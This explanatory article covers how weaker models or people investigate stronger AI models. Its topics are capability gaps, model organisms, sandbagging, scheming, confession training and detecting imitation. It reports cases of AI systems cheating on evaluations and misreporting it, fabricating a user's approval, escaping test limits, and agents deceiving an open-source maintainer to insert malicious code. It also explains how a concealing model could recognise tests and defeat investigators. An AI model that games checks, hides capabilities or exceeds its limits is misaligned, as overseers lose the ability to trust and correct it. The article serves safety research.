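# Sandbagging, collusion and deception by strong AI models under investigation by weaker ones

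## Subjects, investigators and the capability gap

Developers, government institutes and independent research groups examine AI models to find out whether they are safe to release and to keep in use. Other AI models now do much of this work by questioning the model, reading its written reasoning, reviewing records of its actions and reporting what they find. The model being examined is the *subject*, and the model, person or mixed team examining it is the *investigator*. The investigator is sometimes less capable than the subject, and this difference is the *capability gap*. If the subject behaves the same way whether or not it is being watched, the gap may only make the investigation slower and less complete. The gap may be much harder to overcome if the subject recognises tests, persuades the investigator to overlook problems, or engages in *sandbagging*, deliberately performing below its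 ability on a test.

### What an investigation has to find out

The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, splits oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards. An investigation can take place at any of these stages. A routine monitor only has to allow or stop an action, whereas an investigator has to judge the model's capabilities, tendencies or goals.

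Verdicts on capability can be very specific. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic asked whether the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. As a precaution, it treated the answer as yes. It also asked whether the model could replace the scarce specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon, and answered no. For several of the tests, Anthropic used a version without the usual safety training, because the ordinary version refuses some of the questions and a test score doesn't distinguish refusal from ignorance.

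A model's tendencies need a separate assessment, because a capability score may not predict them. The AI Security Institute put five leading models through 475 test runs each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online, and some worked around the network restrictions meant to contain them. Stronger models were no more likely to cheat than weaker ones, and the Institute attributed the behaviour more to training than to capability. Five models are a small sample, but the result shows that how a model behaves can be unrelated to how capable it is.

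Conclusions about a model's aims are the hardest to check, because one act can serve several aims. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 had worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In one case, a deletion needed the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. That inference is reasonable, but a model with its own goal would have good reason to leave a similar record.

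Developers act on these verdicts. Anthropic's findings on biology and cybersecurity shaped the safeguards on Fable 5.1, which is open to the public, while only vetted users get direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions. The company also found that some training environments had rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, and it removed those environments from later training runs. A developer may therefore release a model with too little protection if an investigator misses a dangerous ability, or withhold something useful if the investigator reports an ability the model lacks.

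### Why the investigator may be the weaker model

When the subject is the most capable model available, the investigator must be either a copy of the subject or a weaker model. A copy is equally capable but may share whatever flaw the investigation is meant to find.

In a related experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on the safety benchmarks, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it ran the experiment because it may one day want Claude to align its own stronger successors. The experiment shows a weaker model doing useful safety work on a stronger one, but repairing a model is different from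 investigating one, and benchmarks had already identified the failures that Sonnet 5 was to fix.

An older model's habits are also better known, because people have used it for months and other investigators have already examined it. Anthropic used the older Mythos 5 to review a draft of the alignment findings on its successor, Mythos 5.1, with access to many of the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but had reservations about its omissions. But a track record can be incomplete. After an outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its test environment, the partner went back and found that the older Fable 5 had used the same exploit.

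Cost is another reason to use a weaker investigator. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI investigator on 56 models with planted flaws, running it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. That comes to 896 investigations per set, and the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. OpenAI limits the cost of monitoring its own agents by screening most traffic in stages, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Simple classifiers screen the activity first, an AI reviewer reads what they flag, and an investigating agent takes up only the cases that still look suspicious. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers don't flag, but anything they miss outside that sample goes no further.

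Finally, a developer may have restricted the investigator on purpose. Safety classifiers on Fable 5.1 pass many cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8, and requests on biology or AI research to Opus 5. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, about 64% of requests ended up with Opus 4.8. If an outside team built an investigator on Fable 5.1 to examine another model's hacking skills, Opus 4.8 could carry out much of the investigation.

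### Measuring the gap

The simplest way to measure a capability gap is to compare benchmark scores. The research group Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into one general scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives models more credit for doing well on harder benchmarks. Sonnet 5 scores 155.87 and the released Opus 4.8 scores 157.73. The leading reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year, so the gap of 1.86 points is less than two months of progress, and the error ranges of the two scores overlap. In Anthropic's experiment, a weaker model did therefore work on a stronger one, but the gap between them was very small.

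In *AuditBench*, by contrast, the investigator is the stronger model. Haiku 4.5 scores 142.99, more than 15 points above the 127.44 of Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which Sheshadri and colleagues made their main subjects. This lead makes the investigator's failures more informative, but its successes are little evidence of how a weaker investigator would perform.

How much a difference in index points matters depends on the task. Epoch AI describes an index value on its own as an abstract number and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks. A few points separate failure from success where a curve is steep but hardly matter where it is shallow.

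The other common measure is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. It is calculated from who beats whom, and the gap between two players' ratings gives an expected win rate. A player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used Elo to separate general capability from skill at oversight. The general capability ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. Models then played games in which one side tries to evade oversight and the other tries to stop it, and each model received one rating for each role.

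Engels and colleagues describe how a model's skill at a job depends on its general capability. Below some minimum level, the model cannot do the job at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill rises with capability until the model does the job as well as anyone can. They saw this pattern in a counting game with a known perfect strategy, for which language models wrote the playing programs. Once a model was capable enough to find the strategy, further capability did not improve its play.

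So a general capability gap can overstate or understate the gap that matters for a particular check. If the check is easy enough for both models to do perfectly, even a large general gap makes no difference to it. But a small general gap can mean that only the subject can do the check, when the subject is just above the minimum capability required and the investigator is just below it.

A more capable model can be a worse auditor, as an invented case shows. Suppose a model named Birch scores 145 on a general capability index and a model named Cedar scores 155. Birch's developers have trained it on records of past audits. Researchers give both models the same 40 test subjects, each with one planted flaw. Birch finds 28 of the flaws. Cedar finds 19, because it tends to settle on the first plausible explanation while Birch keeps trying odd questions. Birch's result is encouraging if it now has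 to investigate Cedar, but what matters then is how well Birch audits compared with how well Cedar conceals. The test did not measure Cedar's ability to conceal anything.

Auditing skill can also change while general capability stays the same. With ordinary conversation as its only tool, the investigator in *AuditBench* identified the planted flaw in 35.5% of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues then added a tool in which a helper model writes varied opening passages for the subject to continue, and the rate rose to 58.0%. With a different tool, meant to push the subject's internal state towards honesty, the rate fell to 22.3%. The investigator was Haiku 4.5 throughout, so its index score did not change. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, a weak monitor given more computing time to think caught more of a strong agent's misbehaviour.

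### What the investigator can reach

An investigator's chances of success also depend on how much of the subject it can access, which the developer usually decides. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what outside evaluators can learn from different kinds of access, four of which matter here.

| Access | What the investigator gets | What it can reveal |
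|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | The subject's answers to any prompt the investigator writes | Dangerous abilities and bad behaviour that some prompt happens to bring out |
| Reasoning text | The *chain of thought*, which the subject writes before it answers or acts | Whether a poor result reflects inability, refusal or something else |
| Internals | The numbers the subject computes on the way to each word, and sometimes its weights | Signs of hidden knowledge or dishonesty that never reach the text |
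| Permission to train | The right to train a copy of the subject further on chosen examples | Abilities that prompting does not bring out, and so a firmer upper limit on capability |

Access to a model's inputs and outputs only is usually called *black-box*, and access that also includes its internals is called *white-box*. Authors disagree about what lies between. Charnock and colleagues count some kinds of further training as "grey-box" access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to the logs and system prompts of a company that runs someone else's model, without access to the internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes permission to train the model as "outside-the-box" access, together with training data and documents. Because the labels vary, it is safer to ask what an investigator could do than which label applied.

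Investigators also have limited time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

More access does not guarantee a better verdict. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor et al., 2026), a report for the AI Security Institute based partly on 25 expert interviews, rates the chain of thought as the most informative signal for monitoring at present. It calls methods that read internals promising but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. In *AuditBench*, tools that read or alter internals helped with some subjects, but the investigator did best with tools that needed only inputs and outputs.

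### Model organisms and known answers

When an investigator reports no hidden flaw in an ordinary model, nobody knows whether the model has none or the investigator missed one, so nobody can tell how good the investigator is. Researchers therefore test investigators on *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. The term comes from biology, where laboratories study fruit flies and mice in place of subjects that are harder to study.

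Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in the subject models, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. Some subjects learned their behaviour from example conversations, others from invented documents that described it. Many admitted to it when asked, which would make the test too easy, so the researchers trained them further not to confess. At the end of each run, the investigator submitted ten guesses, and another model checked whether any matched the planted behaviour.

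These tests also need subjects with nothing wrong, because otherwise an investigator that suspects every model would score perfectly. In one blind exercise, Anthropic mixed two harmless models with three it had trained to sabotage work, and asked a human auditor, helped by an AI agent, to say which were which.

Investigators' success with model organisms depends partly on how researchers made them. Investigators in *AuditBench* found flaws far more easily in subjects trained on documents than in subjects trained on conversations, although the planted behaviours were the same. A model that has learned not to confess also differs from one that works out for itself how to mislead an investigator. Anthropic's saboteurs had no training in concealment.

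Researchers worry most about *scheming*, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers so it can pursue them later. Scheming is a hypothesis about some present or future models. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, it found no sandbagging or long-running strategic deception, but it also ranked the model among the most capable it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

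## Why a subject's intent to conceal might make the gap decisive

A capability gap is *decisive* if no feasible investigation can distinguish a concealing subject from a harmless one better than chance. A cooperative subject can make up for much of a gap by explaining itself, so the argument for a decisive gap depends mainly on subjects that intend to make the investigation fail.

### Cooperative, adversarial and unintentionally misleading subjects

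A *cooperative subject* tries to help the investigator reach a true verdict, while an *adversarial subject* chooses its behaviour so that the investigator reaches a false one. Both definitions apply to one verdict at a time, because a model could be frank about its knowledge of chemistry but misleading about its plans. They depend on the subject's aim rather than on whether its statements are true, since a cooperative subject can be wrong about itself and an adversarial subject can mislead by choosing which truths to tell.

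An *unintentionally misleading subject* misleads because its training rewarded whatever convinced the graders, not because it aims for a particular verdict. Suppose a new investigator took over, and the answers that had fooled the old one now led to the truth. An adversarial subject would switch to different answers, but an unintentionally misleading one would keep giving the same ones.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares checking an AI model's research to reviewing an employee's work. The employee may make ordinary mistakes, may polish the work to get a good review, or may be sabotaging it so that the company fails. Carlsmith argues that work from a possible saboteur should be held to higher standards, because sabotage can stay hidden long after the review and in a wider range of situations. A test that rewards cheating will expose a model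 that only wants high scores, but a saboteur can pass up the reward to avoid detection.

Training can produce a misleading subject by accident. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans would leave a fake diamond in front of the camera. To catch them, the developers train a "reporter", a part added to the system to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to label correctly.

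In that training, two very different reporters would give the same answers on every case that people have labelled correctly. The *direct translator* reports what the system has worked out about the diamond. The *human simulator* reports what a person watching the video would believe. Where people have labelled a case wrongly, training favours the simulator because it copies their mistake. The simulator has no wish to deceive anyone, but it starts giving wrong answers once the system finds plans that fool the people watching.

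*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in using AI agents to do safety research and to assess their own successors. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Today's mistakes are often easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to become harder to spot as agents take on work that is harder to check.

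The distinction between misleading by accident and on purpose may break down as models improve. *Deep Deceptiveness* argues that general, useful habits of thought can combine into deception even though no single step looks deceptive. If so, a developer could train away every visible sign of deceptive intent and still end up with an adversarial subject.

### The two balls

A capability gap could lower the investigator's success rate, increase the work needed for a reliable verdict, or rule one out entirely. A lower success rate does not by itself make a reliable verdict impossible, because an investigator that usually fails may still succeed by trying many times.

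A colour-blind investigator has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. A stranger says he can tell them apart. She holds the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the stranger sees colour, he is right every time, but if he is lying, he can only guess and has a 1/2 chance of passing each round. A liar's chance of passing 20 rounds is (1/2)<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million, so the investigator can reliably test his claim even though she can't see the colours herself.

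If a more skilled liar survives each round with probability 0.9, the investigator has a one-in-ten chance of catching him in a single round instead of one in two. She then needs 132 rounds to get the same assurance as before. If he survives each round with probability 0.99, she needs 1,380. The test is useless only if the liar is certain to survive every round.

These numbers assume that the rounds are independent. If one ball has a scratch, a colour-blind stranger who notices it will pass every round, however many there are. The test shows only that the stranger can tell the balls apart, not how he does it.

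Suppose instead that the stranger sees colour but wants to seem colour-blind, and so answers at random. Any particular series of 20 answers then has probability (1/2)<sup>20</sup>, just as it would if he really were colour-blind. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses leaves their odds unchanged. An investigator who started 30% sure that the stranger was pretending will still be 30% sure after any number of rounds.

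To pass as colour-blind, the stranger has to know how a colour-blind person would perform and match it. If he answered wrongly every time, he would give himself away, because 20 wrong answers in a row are as unlikely by luck as 20 right ones.

### What a weak verifier can prove

Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an *interactive proof*. A *verifier* with limited computing power questions a *prover* that has unlimited power and may lie. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and László Babai introduced it independently the same year. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true statement (*completeness*), and no prover, however powerful, can convince the verifier of a false one except with small probability (*soundness*).

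In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers a verifier can check by questioning a prover it doesn't trust. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. Many of these problems seem far too hard for the verifier to solve alone. A huge gap in computing power therefore doesn't stop a weak verifier from checking what a dishonest prover tells it. Proposals to have AI models debate in front of a weaker judge draw on the same theory.

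The theorem has two limits that matter for investigating AI models. First, it covers only precise mathematical statements, and "this model will not sabotage its work" is not one. Second, soundness only protects the verifier from accepting a false statement. A prover can always feign ignorance by deliberately giving a bad proof of a true statement.

An investigator can confirm from a subject's behaviour that it has an ability, but behaviour alone can't confirm that it lacks one. Most safety claims are that the model lacks something, such as a hidden aim or the ability to help build a weapon.

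### The argument for a decisive gap

Pretended colour-blindness works because nothing the investigator observes depends on the truth. For a capability gap to be decisive, a subject has to achieve the same thing across a whole investigation. The argument that a strong adversarial subject could do so has five premises:

1. The subject can tell when an investigator is examining it.
2. It has a stable reason to conceal.
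3. It can predict what the investigator will notice.
4. It controls the evidence.
5. The investigator has no advantage that makes up for being less capable.

If all five hold, the subject can produce whatever evidence a harmless model would produce, and the investigator can only guess. If any of them fails, the investigator may still succeed less often or need more resources because of the gap, but it no longer follows that success is impossible.

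**Recognising tests.** A subject that hides its aims has to recognise tests almost perfectly, because mistaking one for real use may reveal exactly what it meant to hide. It could avoid the risk by behaving well everywhere, but then it would never act on its aims. However, it may only need to recognise one signal that tests never contain. Roger (2025), in *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, imagines a password that AI models would pass to one another at the start of a rebellion. An investigator who typed it would see the bad behaviour at once, but nobody is likely to guess it. AI investigators may also give their tests away. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that a research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher probably wouldn't do.

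The argument assumes that the subject has a stable reason to conceal. Roger describes what a scheming model could gain from sandbagging. It might seem bad at hacking so that its developer releases it with weak security, or fail at a promising line of safety research so that people abandon the work. But these reasons only apply to a model that has long-term goals, understands its situation and plans accordingly. Carlsmith thinks it quite unlikely that current models are scheming. He adds that a model can contribute to research without long-term goals of its own, because each task may have only a short-term target. Others have told him that any model doing serious science at the level of top humans would scheme by default. The assumption of a stable reason is probably the weakest premise for present models, and it's the one an investigator can't settle by asking the subject.

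A strong model may be able to predict a weaker investigator well, as the human simulator in *Eliciting latent knowledge* does when it gives the answers a human would give. But it can't predict a fair coin toss, so an investigator who draws tests at random from a large set forces it to prepare for all of them. In 1986 Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that the verifier in an interactive proof can even reveal its coin tosses as it makes them, if the proof is given two extra rounds and the prover can't foresee later tosses. Randomness only helps, though, if at least one test in the set would expose the model.

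When an investigator can only converse with the subject, the subject produces all the evidence. An investigator who can also examine the model's internals or train it can get evidence that the subject controls less. Roger points out that a model chooses its words but has little influence over how training changes it, because the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers using a formula rather than the model's reasoning. Roger also warns that a sufficiently capable model might find ways to interfere with training.

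Evidence from inside the model also has problems. Anthropic has published research noting that a lie detector only scores assertions, so a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false. Training a model against a detector may also make the detector unreliable. *Avoiding AI Deception (2025)* found that such training reduced deception if the detector caught most lies, the model learned from answers it had not freshly written, and a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Under other conditions, the model could learn to evade the detector.

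Even a reward for honest reporting can fail as in the case of the two balls. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, to discourage the human simulator. A reporter could earn that reward by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video. Its answers would vary widely but reveal nothing about the diamond.

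Taken literally, the premise that investigators have no offsetting advantage is false in most investigations today, because a developer can run the subject as often as it likes, choose the questions and alter copies of the model. These advantages only help if someone uses them. According to Roger, robust testing requires good tests, enough computing power, permission to train the model, and people suspicious enough to check that the training and test prompts don't differ in ways the model could exploit. An outside team with only a few days and chat access may have none of these.

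The argument that a subject's intent to conceal makes the capability gap decisive is strongest when the investigator can only talk to the subject, because the subject then controls the evidence. If the investigator can also train the subject, the argument holds only for a subject far more capable than one that is merely good at pretending.

### Who believes the gap is decisive

The best-known pessimistic works stop short of claiming that the problem is impossible to solve. Christiano and colleagues deliberately study the worst case. In their method, a "builder" proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it fails. A single coherent counterexample defeats the proposal, however unlikely it is. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's call for solutions, described the problem as unsolved in the worst case and added that such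 cases may or may not come up in practice. Every known method fails in some imaginable case, but that doesn't show that no method could work, or that a real model would defeat the methods we have.

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that people are not on course to solve the difficulties in time, on the first attempt that matters, but he doesn't claim that any of them is impossible to solve, even for ordinary human science, given 100 years and unlimited retries. For anyone who has to decide before the deadline, though, a problem that needs more time and attempts than are available can be much the same as an impossible one.

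Carlsmith is more hopeful, and describes three ways to get useful safety research despite the risk of scheming. The models may turn out not to scheme, developers may detect or prevent scheming, or developers may get good work from schemers by checking it very strictly. He finds the last option frightening and would use it only until scheming can be ruled out. He also expects it to work better for experiments and mathematics than for conceptual arguments, where reviewers must rely mostly on their own judgement.

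Roger comes closest to saying where the gap might become decisive. He thinks it is easy to stop models below human level from underperforming on purpose, and perhaps also easy around human level. For superintelligent models, he calls the problem "brutal" and thinks developers should probably not rely on solving it. He proposes solving alignment with models of roughly human ability before building anything much stronger, though he calls this a very scary plan.

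### What the gap costs when the subject cooperates

A cooperative subject has no reason to conceal, so the argument for a decisive gap fails at its second premise. Some of the abilities assumed in the other premises can then help the investigator. For example, the subject can point out what it predicts the investigator will overlook and report tests it recognises as badly designed.

A large enough gap could still leave an investigator unable to answer some questions even if the subject hides nothing. The subject may not know its own tendencies, and it may struggle to explain what it does know. Carlsmith doubts that AI assistance could enable average crowd workers to evaluate new research in string theory. Bowkis and colleagues go further and argue that some solutions may depend on concepts or learned patterns that people can't follow at all, which would make errors in those solutions impossible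 to identify. But a cooperative subject can at least look for a simpler argument that the investigator can check.

More help from the subject doesn't always give more assurance, either. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor isn't scheming, but all relying on the same unproven theory of how models behave. Suppose, for illustration, that ten independent tests would each miss a schemer half the time. The chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. If there is also a 5% chance that a shared assumption is wrong and makes every test miss, the overall chance rises about fiftyfold, to roughly 5%. An investigator in the two-ball test would make the same mistake by counting 20 rounds as 20 pieces of evidence without checking the balls for scratches.

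Finally, the investigator rarely knows at the start that the subject is cooperative. An adversarial subject would claim to be cooperative as well.

### How cooperative current models are

The AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, published in July 2026 as *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, provide some evidence on this. Each of the five models had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system by hacking within stated limits. The Institute counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule to get its result. All five models cheated, although nobody had prompted them to.

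According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Claude Mythos Preview cheated in 7.8% of runs, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%. With 475 runs per model, chance alone could move each figure by two or three percentage points, so the order of models with similar rates means little. The true rates may be higher because an AI monitor reviewed the runs and may have missed some attempts.

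Most of this cheating is not adversarial by the definitions above. The models were trying to finish the task, whereas a model that wanted to hide its skill at hacking would have had more reason to fail. But undetected cheating would still have misled the investigator by making the models look more capable than they were.

The models' answers to later questions are better evidence of how cooperative they are. When the Institute asked whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, they didn't consistently admit it, and they described their conduct as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but called it permitted, which may have been an honest misunderstanding. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it adjusts how much it writes, and that GPT-5.6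 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of unauthorised action in 40% of its cases. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

A more serious case came to light on 28 July 2026. The Institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test and found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, reports that the agents, built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had invented online identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The agents were deceiving an outsider, not the investigator, but they showed some of the skills that an adversarial subject would need.

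Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make models more honest. *The MASK Benchmark (2025)* measured whether models state what they believe, separately from whether their beliefs are correct. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest about them.

Overall, the evidence suggests that current models are not reliably cooperative, but there is little sign that they are adversarial towards their investigators. Most of what the Institute saw is consistent with models having learned in training to get results.

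### Training models to confess

A confession is more useful than a denial because the investigator can check it. If a subject admits that it has been emailing a user's location to a stranger, the investigator can look for the emails. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to confess.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In half of them the model gave a false answer to a school-level question, and in all of them it then answered truthfully when asked whether its response had been correct. The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret second objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and instructed it to keep the objective strictly confidential.

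Before the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards it almost always admitted having one, and it made false confessions in at most 1% of cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives that questioning found with the share of confessions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The model still pursued the secret objectives as successfully as before, so the training had changed only its willingness to talk about them.

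Most of the effect disappeared when Li and colleagues trained the model only to admit errors they had written into its responses, without training it to make those errors itself. The effect also mostly disappeared when the admissions matched the facts but contradicted what the model believed. These results suggest that the training worked by changing how the model reports its own beliefs, and that teaching it apologetic phrases would not have been enough.

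It's doubtful how far this extends to a scheming model. GPT-4.1 was keeping a secret because it was instructed to, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may be a weak incentive. The training also reduced how often the model followed its developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them, from 72% to 61%, so some confessions may have been plain disobedience. And a model can only confess to an aim it can put into words, which it may not be able to do if it picked up the aim gradually in training.

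A developer might prefer to leave the original model unchanged and train only a copy to confess. Li and colleagues tried this, showing the copy records of the original's work and questioning it as though the work were its own. This method detected secret objectives slightly less well and recovered fewer details about them. It also became vulnerable to decoys, which were innocent-sounding objectives that the researchers supplied as a cover story.

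Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite*, tested honesty training in five situations where Claude models lie. In one, a model followed secret instructions written in a cipher and denied having any, which imitates a subject with knowledge its investigator lacks. The researchers used only training examples unrelated to the five situations, since a real investigator wouldn't know the honest answers in those situations. Their best training raised the average rate of honest responses from 27% to 52%, and prompts that encouraged honesty brought it to 65%.

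Lie detection was harder to improve. Asking a model to classify its own statements as true or false gave an average AUROC of 0.82. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Using an honesty-trained model as the judge raised the average only to 0.88, and more complicated methods that read or altered the model's internals did worse.

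These experiments only test lie detection if the models know that they are lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that many models trained to lie don't meet this condition, which makes both good and bad earlier results hard to interpret. Their post of the same name explains that a model trained to claim the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words by reflex. Most of the seven families of models they surveyed showed only limited evidence of believing the opposite of what they said. Three of the five situations that Wang and colleagues used also involved models trained to lie or conceal. In one of them, the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user. This simulated user called wrong solutions wrong 77% of the time, but also called correct solutions wrong 40% of the time. Cooney and colleagues have since built 13 models whose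 written reasoning confirms that they know the truth, so future confession training can be tested more fairly.

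## Sandbagging, or hiding a capability from a test

A model sandbags when it deliberately performs below its ability on a test. Golfers use the word for a player who deliberately keeps a high handicap to win bets.

### Five reasons for a low score

Suppose a subject answers 30 of 100 hard virology questions correctly. That may be the best it can do, or it may have refused to answer some of the questions. The investigator may have asked badly, for example by leaving the subject no room to work through a calculation. The score may also be low by chance, or the subject may be sandbagging.

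Chance is the easiest of these to deal with. A subject that gets 30% right in the long run will score between 21 and 39 on about 95% of such tests, and more questions narrow the range. Refusals usually show in the text, and a developer can also test a version of the model without its safety training. The remedy for poor prompting is better *elicitation*, meaning any technique for getting a model to show its full ability, such as clearer instructions, worked examples, tools or further training.

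Elicitation can raise a subject's score whether the subject was sandbagging or had been prompted poorly. A higher score therefore shows that the first one was too low, but not that the subject underperformed on purpose. If the score doesn't rise, the subject may lack the ability or may have resisted elicitation.

The word "deliberately" is also a problem, because hidden underperformance can arise without any plan on the model's part, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge with training that only suppresses it, or may train a model to stop refusing openly and end up with one that underperforms without saying so. A malicious developer could also train a model to fail the tests that regulators care about. Because motives are hard to establish, experimenters mostly study *conditional underperformance*,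 in which a model does worse in some situations than it demonstrably can in others.

A model can also choose a lower score without hiding anything. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes four test runs in which the model found a way to cheat, decided on ethical grounds not to use it, and submitted a lower-scoring answer. These runs don't count as sandbagging because cheating wasn't the ability under test.

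### Password-locked models

In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues defined sandbagging for AI models. According to Taylor and colleagues' summary, van der Weij's team showed that a prompt can make a language model underperform specifically on tests of dangerous capabilities. The team's models could also adjust their performance to resemble a less capable system's.

In the same year, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues used *password-locked models* to test elicitation. They trained these models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a certain string, the password. Anyone with the password can measure what the model can really do. Because the password restores the ability, training must have hidden it rather than destroyed it, so a password-locked model can serve as a model organism for sandbagging.

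Anthropic tried to train a model that would keep sandbagging after safety training. The sandbagging training reduced the model's performance on a dangerous-capability test to 36.1% of normal. The researchers then trained it not to refuse, as a developer might before such a test, and this training also worked.

In experiments of this kind, the people trying to elicit a capability already know that the model is hiding something, but an investigator with an unfamiliar model first has to find out whether it is.

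### Imitating a weaker model

Suppose an investigator has only the subject's answers and is weighing two hypotheses. Under S, the subject is strong and is imitating a certain weaker model. Under W, it is no better than that weaker model. When the subject gives answer *a* to a question, the evidence for S over W is the likelihood ratio

P(*a* | S) / P(*a* | W).

A perfect imitator gives each answer exactly as often as the weaker model would, so the ratio for each question is 1. The ratio for a whole test is the product of these ratios, so it is also 1, however long the test is. The investigator ends with the same odds she started with, as she did with the stranger who pretended to be colour-blind.

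Imitating a weaker model is harder than feigning colour-blindness, because a weak model's answers follow a pattern rather than being random. It mostly gets easy questions right and hard ones wrong, and it makes some mistakes more often than others. On a test with 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, a weaker model that gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right averages 60 out of 100. A clumsy imitator could match that average by getting 60% of each kind right, but it would answer only about 30 of the easy questions correctly. The real weaker model would do that badly on the easy questions less than once in ten million tests.

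Psychologists face a similar problem when a patient may be faking memory loss. In a forced-choice test, the patient studies some items and later has to pick each one out of a pair. Over 100 pairs, someone who remembers nothing should score about 50 by guessing. Guessing produces a score of 40 or less about 3% of the time, and a score of 30 or less about once in 25,000 tests. Psychologists can therefore detect a faker who keeps picking the wrong item, but not one who scores 50.

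Even then, if the psychologist repeats the test, the faker has to copy the spread of honest scores as well as their average. An honest guesser scores between 48 and 52 only about 38% of the time, and would do so on five tests in a row less than 1% of the time.

The imitation argument applies only to the subject's answers on questions where it imitates. An investigator may have other reasons to expect more ability than those answers show, such as the subject's size or the computing power used to train it. She may see the subject use the ability when it thinks nobody is testing it. She may also be able to read its internals or train it.

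In practice, a strong model can imitate a weaker one only approximately. If each answer shifts the odds towards the truth by an average factor of 1.01, about 300 questions are enough to reach odds of 20 to 1. But the investigator can calculate those odds only if she knows how often the weaker model gives each answer, and with a new subject she usually doesn't know which weaker model to compare it with.

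### The auditing game

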